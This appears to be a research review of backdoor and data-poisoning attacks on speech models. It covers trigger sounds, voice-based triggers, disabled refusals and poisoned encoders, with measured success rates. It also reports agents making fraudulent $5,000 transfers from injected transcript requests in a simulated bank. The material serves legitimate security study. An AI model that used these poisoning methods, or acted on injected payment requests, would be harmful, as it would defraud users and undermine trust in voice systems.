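$$\phi_{\text{out}}(\omega) = \phi_{\text{in}}(\omega) + \phi_A(\omega), \qquad \tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\phi_A}{d\omega}.$$

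The second quantity, $\tau$, is the group delay, roughly how late the sound around each frequency arrives. The output varies between recordings because the speech varies, but the added delay is always the same.

With 5% poisoning, this trigger succeeded between 94.7% and 99.7% of the time across three networks and two datasets of 251 speakers each. The altered speech scored 4.03 on the rating software, compared with 4.08 for clean speech, and Whisper's word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. Xiong and colleagues used no human listeners, so the evidence that people wouldn't notice the trigger comes entirely from software.

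The researchers checked what the network had learned, which was done in few of the other studies. When they kept the altered phase and discarded the other changes, the network named the target speaker in 99.8% of cases. When they kept only the changes in strength that the filter had left behind, the figure was 0.3%. Undoing the phase shift reduced it to 0.1%, about the same as for clean speech. Moving the delay to a neighbouring frequency range cut the success rate from 98.7% to 1.5% or less. The network had learned one specific pattern of delay that ordinary speech is unlikely to contain.

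The backdoor was also more reliable than normal speaker identification when loud music was mixed in. The network correctly identified only 28.7% of speakers in recordings without the trigger, but it still gave the attacker's chosen output for 97.0% of recordings with the trigger.

### Seven attacks on the same footing

The attacks' designers reported most of these figures themselves, and each study used its own data, networks and poisoning rate. The best current check on them is Wang and colleagues' 2026 reproduction of seven attacks. Their default network was trained to distinguish 251 speakers from LibriSpeech.

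| Trigger | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy on clean speech (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.2% | 0.52 |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 0.52 |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 100% | 0.99 |
| Raised pitch and masked sound | 95.8% | 1.05 |
| Audio effect | 97.0% | 0.58 |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 0.76 |
| Room acoustics | 97.9% | 0.27 |

All seven attacks worked, and none lowered clean accuracy enough to be noticed. This makes it unlikely that the earlier successes were flukes or depended on one team's code. But two of the reproductions differ from the attacks they are named after. Wang and colleagues describe the audio effect as a "music jingle convolution", while *Going In Style* used guitar effects. Their emotional trigger modifies the recording, whereas Schoof and colleagues relabelled genuine emotional speech. The "ultrasonic" tone may also have been audible, as the previous section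 explained.

The poisoning rate is a bigger limitation. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, while most of the original experiments poisoned between 0.6% and 10%. If 251 speakers contribute equally, each has about 0.4% of the recordings. After an attacker relabels 20% of the data, the target speaker has about 20%, roughly 50 times the normal share. Anyone who counted the recordings per speaker would notice the imbalance. Even 5% poisoning would give the target more than 13 times the normal share. Poisoned data is easier to hide in a ten-word command set, where each word already has about 10% of the recordings and 1% poisoning raises the target's share to about 11%.

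The reproduction confirms that networks can learn these triggers, but it doesn't show that all seven would work at a poisoning rate low enough for an attacker to conceal. The evidence for low rates comes from separate studies, such as Cai and colleagues' tests at 1%.

### How far the results carry over

The results apply most directly to the parts of a voice agent that are small classifiers. For example, a wake-word detector chooses between "wake" and "ignore", and a bank may use a speaker-recognition model before it lets a caller move money.

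Most of the speaker experiments make the attacker's job easier in one respect, because the network has to name one of the enrolled people even if the voice belongs to a stranger. Wang and colleagues point out that security systems mostly use verification, which compares a voice with a claimed identity and can reject it. A trigger that shifts the network's choice from one name to another might not produce a close enough match to pass.

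Results from small speech classifiers are harder to apply to models that write transcripts or call tools. In these experiments, the trigger only has to make the network output one of its existing labels, such as "left". Changing "pay the plumber" to "pay the second invoice" requires producing several words in the right order while keeping the rest of the transcript believable. A high success rate on ten commands is weak evidence that the same trigger could do this.

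Most of the tests also add the trigger directly to an audio file. Subtle triggers, such as a small change in delay, could degrade most when played over the air, because rooms and loudspeakers add their own delays.

It is also unclear how much more poisoned data a larger model would need. One per cent of 65,000 one-second recordings is about 11 minutes of sound, which one person could prepare in an afternoon. One per cent of a 100,000-hour collection is 1,000 hours. Large speech models are much harder to poison than these classifiers if a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, but they may be about as easy to poison if it requires only a fixed number of examples. Huang and colleagues prefer to compare attacks by the number of poisoned examples, but only within a single data set, and none of these studies set out to test whether the share or the number matters.

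## Poisoning experiments on transcription models and audio language models

Unlike a small classifier, a transcription model outputs whatever words best fit the sound, so a backdoor could insert a complete command into a transcript. In an audio language model, a backdoor could also change which requests the model answers. Since 2024, researchers have planted backdoors in both types of model, sometimes with 100 or fewer poisoned examples. Success depends heavily on the payload and on which parts of the model the attacker can train.

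### Everyday sounds that become commands

Bartolini and colleagues attacked Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model. They knew of only one earlier backdoor in an attention-based transcription model. In their scenario, a robotics lab wants a vehicle to fetch equipment on spoken request. The lab fine-tunes Whisper on recordings from the internet to teach it the names of local robots and areas, unaware that an attacker has tampered with the recordings.

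To create this dataset, the researchers wrote 100 instructions and had seven people record each one. They used 560 of the 700 recordings for training, then added noisy copies and some clips of background noise alone, which brought the training set to 1,700 examples. The noisy examples make the dataset more attractive to download, since a lab would want a model that copes with noise.

The triggers were ordinary sounds for an industrial building: a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm with either two or three beeps. The five payloads included "Reboot" and "Move forward and stop". Only one, "Hey RV, stop", was among the 100 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned five models for every combination of trigger, payload and poisoning rate, 500 in all.

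When the trigger came just before or after speech, the average success rate approached 90% for every sound with 5% of the examples poisoned (about 85 of 1,700). Four of the triggers did about as well when played alone, but the hydraulic lift barely reached 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it sounded too much like the background noise in the clean training data. Some of those clean examples paired noise with an empty transcript, which would have trained the model to output nothing for similar sounds. Backdoors in small classifiers have the same problem when the trigger is common in clean data.

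The length of the phrase made no consistent difference. The success rate for "Move forward and stop" was slightly lower than for "Reboot" with the car horn and about 17.5 points higher with the hydraulic lift. The longest phrase tested had four words, so Bartolini and colleagues go well beyond the evidence when they conclude that payloads of any length would work. A fraudulent bank transfer might need a longer phrase that includes a name, an amount and an account number.

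On clean speech, the poisoned models' word error rates stayed within about 0.5 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. But the test recordings came from the same seven people reading the same 100 instructions. A model could do well on these recordings and still have become much worse at transcribing other speech, as happened to the Qwen model that Krčo and colleagues poisoned. The lab in the scenario might not notice or care, since it only needs those instructions.

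The payload also appeared alongside the speaker's real words. The model only had to learn to transcribe a car horn as "shut down", much as it learned the robots' names.

### Replacing the whole transcript

Fortier and colleagues tested four attacks on an audio language model they built from an encoder, a connector and TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The trigger was always a typewriter click. Depending on the attack, it was meant to make the model transcribe any speech as "This is a malicious sentence", label any emotion "angry", label any speaker "female", or give any speaker's age as 25. The researchers poisoned 5% of the data for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks. They repeated the attacks with four encoders and counted a transcript as a success only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

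| Encoder | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| HuBERT | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| Whisper | 93.4% | 99.4% |

Attack success ranged from 51.8% (for age with wav2vec 2.0) to 99.4% across the four tasks. Attacks on wav2vec 2.0 were generally the weakest, except for transcription.

Poisoning did not make transcription worse. The poisoned WavLM model had a word error rate of 2.1% on clean audiobook recordings, compared with 2.5% for an unpoisoned model. Changes in emotion recognition accuracy on clean speech varied much more, from a 6.5-point drop with HuBERT to an 8.9-point gain with Whisper. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused so large a gain. The test set included only about nine actors, so chance probably explains much of the variation, and gaps of a few points mean little.

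One click was enough to attack the prediction of emotion, gender and age, but the transcription attack failed until the researchers repeated the click throughout the recording. They explain that a click mainly affects the part of the encoder's output close to it in time. A model can base a single label on one moment, but it has to ignore all the speech to replace a transcript. Bartolini and colleagues needed only one horn sound because their attack didn't have to remove the speaker's words. Repeating the click in the emotion attack lowered its success by about 10 points, perhaps because the model began to treat the clicks as noise.

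The transcription attack is less practical because the clicks have to repeat for as long as the speech lasts, which gives people nearby more chance to notice them. If ordinary typing could trigger the backdoor, a call centre would discover it within hours. Fortier and colleagues used a single recording of a click, so they didn't test whether other keyboards would trigger it too.

### Which part of the model learns the trigger

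Because the system has three separate parts, Fortier and colleagues could test what each contributes. If $E$ is the encoder, $C$ the connector, $L$ the language model and $q$ the written instruction, the output for a recording $x$ is

$$f(x) = L\big(C(E(x)),\,q\big).$$

They first protected one part at a time by taking it from a clean system, freezing it so that training could not change it, and training the other two on poisoned data. Then they did the reverse, training only one part on poisoned data while keeping the other two clean and frozen. These tests all used the WavLM encoder.

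| Parts trained on poisoned data | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

Poisoning only the encoder worked almost as well as poisoning the whole model. The encoder learned to turn clicks into numbers that a clean connector and language model then converted into the malicious sentence. The language model could not learn the transcription backdoor when it was the only part poisoned. However, Fortier and colleagues trained only small add-on modules in it and left its original weights unchanged, so an attacker who could retrain the whole language model might do better.

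A clean encoder gave little protection if the attacker could train the connector and language model. Those two parts learned to detect the click 91% of the time, even though it barely changed the encoder's output. In an unpoisoned system, the outputs for recordings with and without the click had a cosine similarity close to 1, which means they pointed in almost the same direction. A tiny difference can still be a reliable signal if it is the same in every poisoned example.

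In the last set of tests, Fortier and colleagues took one part from the fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other two parts on clean data. Of all the tests, these are closest to what happens when a developer downloads a ready-made part.

| Part reused from the poisoned system | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 0.0% | 19.1% |
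| Language model | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Only the encoder passed on a backdoor, and it worked for emotion but not for gender or age. Random guessing among six emotions would give "angry" about 17% of the time, so the emotion figures for the reused connector and language model are little evidence of a backdoor.

To see where the backdoors disappeared, the researchers compared recordings with and without clicks at two points in the system. At the output of the poisoned encoder, the average similarity was 0.62 for transcription and 0.77 to 0.87 for the other tasks, so the backdoor was still present. After the newly trained connector, the recordings were almost identical again for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, the similarity was 0.93, so part of the difference remained.

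Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training erases a backdoor when the payload plainly contradicts the recording. A fearful voice could pass for an angry one, but nobody would hear an audiobook passage as "This is a malicious sentence". They didn't test this. Another possible reason is that the parts of the original system learned the backdoor together. The original connector would have learned to convert the encoder's response to a click into that sentence, while a new connector trained without poisoned examples would not. This would also explain why the backdoor could succeed 95.9% of the time when the encoder was trained against the same connector and language model it was later used with.

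### An encoder that stops working when a siren sounds

A backdoor in an encoder is more likely to survive if the attacker doesn't need a particular output. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) consider an attacker who downloads a public encoder, alters it and uploads the altered copy. The attacker doesn't know how the copy will be used, so the payload makes it fail at whatever task it is used for.

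They trained the encoder to produce the same fixed output $v$ whenever a siren was present, while its output for ordinary recordings stayed useful. If $x'$ is any recording with the siren and $g$ is whatever a developer later builds on top of the encoder, then

$$E(x') \approx v \quad\text{and so}\quad g\big(E(x')\big) \approx g(v).$$

The result hardly depends on what the person said. Training $g$ on clean data cannot fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the words. The malicious sentence in Fortier and colleagues' attack was less robust, because it depended on later parts of the system interpreting the encoder's signal in a particular way.

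Yun and colleagues tested altered versions of HuBERT and WavLM on nine tasks after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the HuBERT results are below. Higher is better except for word error rate.

| Task and measure | Unpoisoned encoder, siren | Poisoned encoder, no siren | Poisoned encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising single words, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
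| Recognising what a command asks for, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Identifying speakers, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Recognising emotions, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

The first column of results shows that an unpoisoned encoder could handle the siren, so the siren did not just drown out the speech. The backdoor also made the encoder less accurate in ordinary use. Without a siren, accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 81.9% to 76.9%, and it fell to 70.2% when the backdoor was built around a dog's bark instead. A developer might notice the drop by comparing the altered encoder with the original on that task.

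Sirens are common in cities, so this backdoor would often activate by accident. Yun and colleagues therefore tried a trigger with two parts, a beep followed by a bark. It raised the word error rate to 81.9%. With the bark first, the rate was 12.5%, and neither sound had much effect alone. An attacker could use such a trigger to make accidental activation rarer, though the researchers tested it only on transcription.

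This backdoor would mostly stop the bank's phone agent from understanding calls. An attacker could put the agent out of service but could not choose what payment it made. The backdoor may be a greater danger to voice checks, because the siren raised the system's equal error rate from 5.5% to 31.3% when it had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person. Yun and colleagues did not measure how often a stranger would pass at a threshold the bank had already set. They found that lengthy retraining of the whole model on plenty of labelled speech greatly weakened the transcription attack.

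### Triggers that switch off refusals

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) chose a payload possible only in models that can converse, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with fraud. They poisoned three audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, so that they would still refuse such a request in ordinary speech but answer it when the recording had a trigger. The triggers were changes in speed, volume or accent, emotional tone, and background noise.

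The researchers created AudioSafe, a set of 2,000 spoken requests covering nine kinds of harm, and added triggers to 5% of the training portion, or at most 100 recordings. They also tested the models on three existing sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench. The table gives averages over the three models. The "no trigger" columns are 100% minus the models' refusal rate on harmful requests without a trigger.

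| Trigger | AudioSafe, harmful answers with trigger | AudioSafe, not refused, no trigger | AdvBench, harmful answers with trigger | AdvBench, not refused, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Emotion | 100% | 0.7% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 0.7% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 1.1% | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 29.7% |

Speed, emotion and noise triggers all produced strong backdoors that also worked on new sets of requests. With only 3% of the data poisoned, the emotion trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time. Some triggers reached 85.6% success on MiniCPM-o with 2% poisoned.

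The accent's success rates overstate its effect as a trigger. On AudioSafe, the accent did make a difference, especially in MiniCPM-o, where it succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% in Qwen2-Audio and 40.7% in Qwen2.5-Omni. On AdvBench, however, the poisoned models failed to refuse 45.3% of requests even without the accent, so the 53.0% success rate with it reflects general damage to the models' refusals more than a backdoor. On MaliciousInstruct, another existing set, the accent succeeded only 8.0% of the time, while the models failed to refuse 19.3% of clean requests.

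The success rates may be high partly because the payload is easy to learn. The model can already answer questions, so the trigger only has to switch it from refusing to answering, which is closer to choosing between two labels than to producing a sentence the attacker picked. Such a backdoor would still matter in an agent, because a refusal sometimes prevents a harmful action, but Lin and colleagues tested only answers, not actions.

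They also compared the models' errors during training with those of models trained on clean data, and found little difference. Someone monitoring the training would be unlikely to notice the tampering, especially since a real victim would have no clean run to compare it with.

### Why volume fails as a trigger

The volume trigger's success on AudioSafe never exceeded 6.2% in any of the models, at any amount of poisoning Lin and colleagues tried. They suggest that the encoders are less sensitive to loudness than to other features of sound, but they did not measure this.

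One way it could happen is through software that adjusts every recording to a standard level before the encoder receives it. Making a recording louder multiplies each sample by some number $\alpha$. If the software then divides the recording by its own average level, written $\text{rms}$, the change cancels out:

$$\frac{\alpha x}{\text{rms}(\alpha x)} = \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}.$$

If software normalizes the volume of every recording before the model receives it, the model cannot learn a volume trigger, however many poisoned examples it trains on. Even without normalization, a model might learn to disregard volume, because it varies with people's distance from the microphone and does little to identify the words. Comparing the encoders' outputs for loud and quiet copies of the same recording would show whether they preserve information about volume.

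The results for clean requests complicate this explanation. If a model cannot tell a loud request from a normal one, the poisoned examples contradict the clean ones, and its refusals should weaken for both. Refusals did weaken for clean requests, but the models gave harmful answers to even fewer of the triggered ones. Refusals and harmful answers may not be exact opposites, since a confused reply is neither.

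The failure applies to a constant change in volume, but other uses of loudness may still work. Cai and colleagues' trigger for speaker-recognition networks worked by raising and lowering the volume in a fixed pattern. Dividing a recording by its average volume would not remove that pattern.

### Backdoors in learned prompts

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without changing the model. Some developers adapt a large audio model by prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short list of numbers that is supplied with each input. These numbers work like a written instruction, but they are learned in training and need not correspond to any words. Other companies can supply such prompts as a service.

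In *TrojanWave*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in the learned prompt, so that a faint trigger in the sound makes the unmodified model choose the attacker's label. Unlike most audio backdoors, the attack needs only a few training examples and no retraining of the model. They tested the attack and a method for cleaning malicious prompts on 11 sets of audio classification tasks.

Checking the model's weights against the official release would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in a learned prompt stored in a separate file. The backdoor is also easy to remove, since deleting the prompt restores the original model. The attack only changes labels, so it is not evidence that a learned prompt could make a model write a chosen command.

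### Planting with a picture and activating with sound

Some models take in pictures as well as sound and text, and convert them all into a shared numerical representation. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor with one type of input and activate it with another. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, poisoned only the connector in three such models. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the poisoned connector, and a developer combines it with a clean encoder and language model from official sources.

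They used one picture and 49 altered copies of it to train the connector so that the model would answer "This is a backdoor" when these internal numbers fell in a small region. They then altered sounds by computer until their internal numbers fell in the same region. In PandaGPT, a research model from 2023, these sounds produced the full phrase 99.2% of the time, although the poisoned data contained no sound. A backdoor planted with sound and activated with pictures was less reliable, at 74.5%. In a third model, ChatBridge, which has a different type of connector, sounds activated a backdoor planted with pictures 61.0% of the time.

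PandaGPT never produced the phrase for unaltered inputs. However, Wang and colleagues altered the features that the software computes from a recording, not the recording itself, so the trigger is not a sound that anyone can play, like a siren or a click. They did not show that any real sound would produce those features, let alone after passing through a loudspeaker and microphone.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can cross from pictures to sound, but also that PandaGPT was easy to steer without one. Altering the sound features specifically to make a clean version, with an unpoisoned connector, produce the phrase worked 98.5% of the time. The backdoor raised the success rate by less than one percentage point for sound, compared with 18 points for pictures. Its main advantage is that the attacker can prepare the inputs in advance, whereas the attack on the clean model assumes repeated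 feedback from the deployed system.

The connector result is compatible with Fortier and colleagues' finding that a reused connector did not pass on a backdoor, because the two studies treated the encoder and language model differently. Fortier and colleagues trained them on clean data around the poisoned connector, while Wang and colleagues assumed that the developer would leave them unchanged.

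### Comparing the studies

The experiments consistently show that someone who controls a modest part of the training can give these models a backdoor without ruining their performance on the clean tests that the researchers chose, and that the trigger has to be distinct from what the model normally receives. The sound of the hydraulic lift was too similar to the background noise, and a change in volume may never have reached the model.

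The success rates are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Bartolini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the transcript contained an added phrase, while Fortier and colleagues required the output to be one exact sentence and nothing else. Lin and colleagues counted harmful answers, so a model that had stopped refusing altogether would score 100% even without a backdoor. Yun and colleagues' 98.4% is an error rate, which a model could reach by writing nonsense. These numbers therefore don't show that speed is a better trigger than a typewriter click, or that transcription is easier to attack than emotion recognition.

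The same poisoning rate can also require very different amounts of work from an attacker. Five per cent was about 85 recordings for Bartolini and colleagues and at most 100 for Lin and colleagues, but about 18 hours of speech for Fortier and colleagues, whose transcription data totalled roughly 360 hours. The small numbers matter because companies often have only a small dataset for fine-tuning, and an attacker who can reach it doesn't have to poison the enormous collection used to train the model originally. It is unsettled whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. Wang and colleagues kept the number fixed while adding clean examples, but for that test they reported only the connector's error during training, not how often the attack succeeded.

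As Krčo and colleagues point out, the triggers used by Fortier and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues are changes that the attacker makes to the audio when the model is in use. A loudspeaker near the microphone might be enough to add a click or background noise. Attackers can change the speed of their own speech, but to change the speed of someone else's, they need access to the audio on its way to the model.

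## An experiment with agents: a person's voice as the trigger

Fortier and colleagues used a typewriter click as the trigger. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues introduced a trigger that is one named person's ordinary voice, so the attacker only has to wait for that person to speak. They also passed the altered transcripts to agents in a simulated bank and counted how often the agents made a fraudulent transfer.

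Cai and colleagues had used a voice as a trigger in small classifiers, but their attacker had to run each recording through voice conversion software. Here the target's unaltered speech is enough. The attacker can also choose the victim, for example a chief executive or a journalist whose speech is easy to find online. In most tests, the attacker had only two minutes of genuine recordings of the target.

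### Speaker identity inside the encoder

Transcription models mostly retain information about who is speaking, even though they should write the same text for the same words, whoever says them. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers. If the probe can identify the speaker, those numbers still contain the information. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), a probe of Whisper's encoder identified the speaker of Mandarin recordings with 97.5% accuracy at an early layer and 92.0% at the last one. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe also identified accents from the encoder of a larger Whisper model, with 97.0% accuracy.

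Krčo and colleagues got about 98% when they probed their own poisoned models for the target's voice. To test whether the backdoor used this information, they took 16 recordings of the target that triggered the payload in one poisoned model but not in another, and copied the contents of a single late encoder layer from the first model into the second. The second model produced the payload for 12 of the 16 recordings. The encoder had therefore distinguished the speaker before the model generated any text.

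### Success varied by speaker

In the first experiments, the payload replaced the whole transcript with the phrase "I am hacked". The main target was the actor Judi Dench, because VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrities' speech, contains many recordings of her. Krčo and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random choices. They tested it on genuine recordings from sessions they had kept out of training.

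The attack on Dench succeeded 97.0% of the time on Parakeet and 90.2% on Whisper-medium. It succeeded less often on the other four targets. The table gives the Whisper-medium results, with each success rate followed by its standard deviation over the three runs.

| Target | Attack success rate | False activation rate, other VoxCeleb2 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 0.0% |
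| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 0.0% |
| Naomi Watts | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 0.8% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 0.0% |

Even Dench's result varied between runs. No run can exceed 100%, so a mean of 90.2% with that much spread means one of the three runs succeeded only about 74% of the time.

The gap between Dench and the others was wider on some other models. On Parakeet, the success rate for the other four ranged from 38.1% to 80.8%. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, it averaged 20.5% for those four, compared with 92.4% for Dench. Their average was 18.0% on Qwen3-Omni and 19.0% on Voxtral, two other audio language models. Nobody has explained why Dench's voice worked so well, so the averages for the other four are a better guide to what an attacker could expect with a new target.

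Among the Whisper models, the larger ones were easier to attack. The average for the four targets rose from 25.9% on the small model to 59.8% on the medium one and 86.8% on the large one. Koffas and colleagues had similarly found that, among small classifiers, the attack worked better on networks that did better on clean speech. Size is not the only factor, since the rate was low for Qwen3-Omni, which is much bigger than any Whisper model.

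### Similar voices and lost accuracy

A backdoor meant for one person's voice is easier to discover if other people's voices also trigger it. For each target, Krčo and colleagues used speaker-recognition software to find the 16 most similar voices among people not in the training data, and tested 20 recordings of each. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor for Naomi Watts wrongly activated on 10.9% of these recordings, and 10 of the 16 people triggered it at least once. The backdoor for Michael Sheen almost never activated wrongly.

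The rate for Dench was 2.8% on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large, where the attack also succeeded more often (99.5%). A few people accounted for many of the errors. When the researchers tested Whisper-large on people with Dench's accent, all 22 false activations came from two speakers. The software's similarity scores did not reliably identify such people, so an attacker could not easily predict which colleagues or relatives would set off the backdoor.

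How much false activations matter depends on who uses the system. Most of the speech on a personal phone comes from the owner, so occasional false activations by visitors would add little to the total. On a bank's phone line, most activations could be false ones set off by other callers, as with the rare door chime.

On three ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned Whisper-medium never produced the payload. Parakeet produced it on 0.11% of recordings in VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. But Whisper's word error rate rose from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, from 12.48% to 16.21% on VoxPopuli and from 6.69% to 13.24% on FLEURS. A buyer who compared the model with the official release on FLEURS would see nearly twice as many errors. The backdoor would be harder to notice in Parakeet, whose error rate rose by at most 1.57 percentage points on any of the three benchmarks.

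### Noise, echo and telephone sound

The trigger is spread through everything the target says, so it should survive sounds that would drown out a click. Krčo and colleagues tested this by distorting recordings of Dench before giving them to Whisper-medium. The success rate was 90.2% without distortion. It fell to 81.4% with background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, to 83.5% with moderate echo, and to 53.2% when they limited the sound to the frequencies of a traditional telephone line (300 to 3,400 Hz).

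The telephone figure averages very different results. Its standard deviation is 49.0 points, which is possible only if the backdoor activated on nearly all of the recordings in one run and almost none in another. Some of the poisoned models had apparently learned features of Dench's voice that a telephone line removes, while at least one relied on features that the line preserves. An attacker who could test models over a phone line before releasing one could choose one whose backdoor still works, so the average gives a bank little reassurance.

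### Reversing what the speaker said

Krčo and colleagues also tried a payload that would be much harder to spot than "I am hacked". The model would transcribe the target correctly but add or remove a "not", so "I did approve the payment" would become "I did not approve the payment". The model can't learn this as a fixed phrase, because the right place for the change depends on the sentence.

This worked in 35.0% of the recordings where such a change was possible. The unpoisoned model made the same change in 3.4%, presumably through ordinary mistakes. The attack also damaged the model more than the fixed phrase had, raising its word error rate from 6.7% to 19.7% on FLEURS and, even on LibriSpeech, from 3.5% to 6.3%. Testers are therefore most likely to notice the loss of quality with this payload, although its changes are the hardest to spot in a transcript.

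### From a voice to a bank transfer

In the agent test, the compromised front end added its payload, a request to transfer $5,000, to the end of whatever Dench had said. The researchers used two front ends, Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and passed the transcripts to four unmodified agents: GPT-4o and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The simulated bank was adapted from SHADE-Arena, a set of environments for testing whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Software checked whether each transfer had taken place.

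The agent received the transcript as the user's message, with the added request alongside the genuine one. It had no recording to compare with the text. Many prompt injection attacks instead hide a command in a web page or an email, which an agent can at least try to treat as less trustworthy than its user.

Whisper inserted the request in 93.2% of Dench's recordings. Opus, the most compliant agent with Whisper's transcripts, made the transfer in 82.3% of the altered cases, so about 77% of all Dench's recordings led to a transfer ($0.932 \times 0.823$). Haiku, the least compliant, made the transfer in 47.9% of the altered cases, or about 45% of all her recordings. Qwen inserted the request less often, in 77.4% of recordings.

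| Agent | Transfers when Whisper inserted the request | Transfers for all target recordings, Whisper | Transfers when Qwen inserted the request | Transfers for all target recordings, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | about 77% | 76.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | about 66% | 70.8% | about 55% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | about 53% | 94.8% | about 73% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | about 45% | 48.9% | about 38% |

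The combined rates are estimates, since each agent received at most 32 of the altered transcripts per run. GPT-4o's result with Whisper is especially uncertain because its standard deviation was 40.7 points. It made the transfer less than 20% of the time in one run and more than 80% in another. Each run used a separately trained front end, and small differences in how they worded the request may have affected the result. With Qwen's transcripts, GPT-4o was the most compliant and most consistent agent.

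The paper's abstract gives higher figures than the table of results, with insertion in 96.9% of transcripts and execution in up to 87.5%. Their product is about 85%. Krčo and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two percentages equal 31 and 28 out of 32, so they may come from a single batch of transcripts. The table also includes the 94.8% for GPT-4o with Qwen, which is above the abstract's maximum of 87.5%.

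A customer usually speaks more than once during a call, so the backdoor can be triggered several times. At 45% per recording, three independent attempts would produce at least one transfer 83% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts in the same call share a voice, microphone and agent and so are unlikely to be independent.

### How far the bank result carries

The experiment shows that a poisoned speech model can cause an unmodified agent to move money. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen at a real bank, because the agent test used only one task and one target, the person for whom the fixed phrase had worked best. With "I am hacked", insertion on Whisper-medium averaged 58% for the other four speakers. At that insertion rate, the combined rate for Opus would be about 48% instead of 77%.

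All five targets came from the same collection of celebrity recordings. For the bank-transfer version of Whisper, the researchers checked clean transcription only on LibriSpeech, which they had also used in training, so a buyer's tests might reveal more damage. Qwen wrote transcripts for another agent in this test, so an audio language model that makes the payment call itself might behave differently.

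The agents are also older than those now in use (GPT-4o dates from 2024). A newer agent might be more suspicious of a payment request added to an unrelated question, or better at completing the transfer. It would help to know how often these four agents make the same transfer when the customer really asks for it. If Haiku often fails at genuine transfers too, its 47.9% suggests limited ability rather than caution.

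The attacker's main difficulty is first getting control of fine-tuning and then having the bank deploy the model unchanged. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper, but not reliably from Qwen. Disguising callers' voices also weakened the backdoor unless the attacker had prepared for it, and asking the customer to confirm could stop a transfer that the agent had already accepted.

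Checking the caller's voice would not help, because the caller is the real customer. An unwanted payment would not necessarily indicate an attack either. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents shared by several people and compares each tool call with what the speaker wanted and was authorised to request. With no attacker involved, four recent agents made at least one unauthorised tool call in 21.81% to 71.81% of the episodes with tools. If a bank's agent made errors at a similar rate, the bank could easily mistake a payment triggered by a backdoor for an ordinary error.

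### Other agents with compromised speech input

Few tests follow an attack from speech to an agent's action. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on agents that take in audio. They concluded that researchers had not sufficiently evaluated attacks that start with speech and end in consequential actions, and they found little testing of acoustic backdoors in complete agents. Several other experiments from 2026 cover parts of the process from speech to action.

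The noise-removal backdoor in *Ouroboros* also requires no action from the attacker after deployment, because its trigger is speech that is already clean. With 60 phone recordings made in a quiet room, one poisoned model output silence every time and another did so 96.7% of the time. A different version replaced the speaker's words with "this is a test", and Whisper transcribed exactly that phrase in 84.15% of cases for one model and 46.24% for another. An agent could therefore receive a false request even if its transcription model had no backdoor, although the researchers didn't test this with an agent. The attacker also can't target a particular person, because anyone who calls from a quiet room would trigger the backdoor, and the service would soon get complaints.

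Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, consider what an attacker could do with a compromised online transcription service that many robots share. They inserted short safety warnings into the transcripts that a simulated home robot received, without poisoning a speech model, and recorded which action the robot's language model chose. "Robot must stop immediately" stopped the robot in 33.9% of single-warning trials, averaged over four models and several defensive prompts. A warning about a liquid spill, which the model could compare with the camera image, worked only 2.4% of the time.

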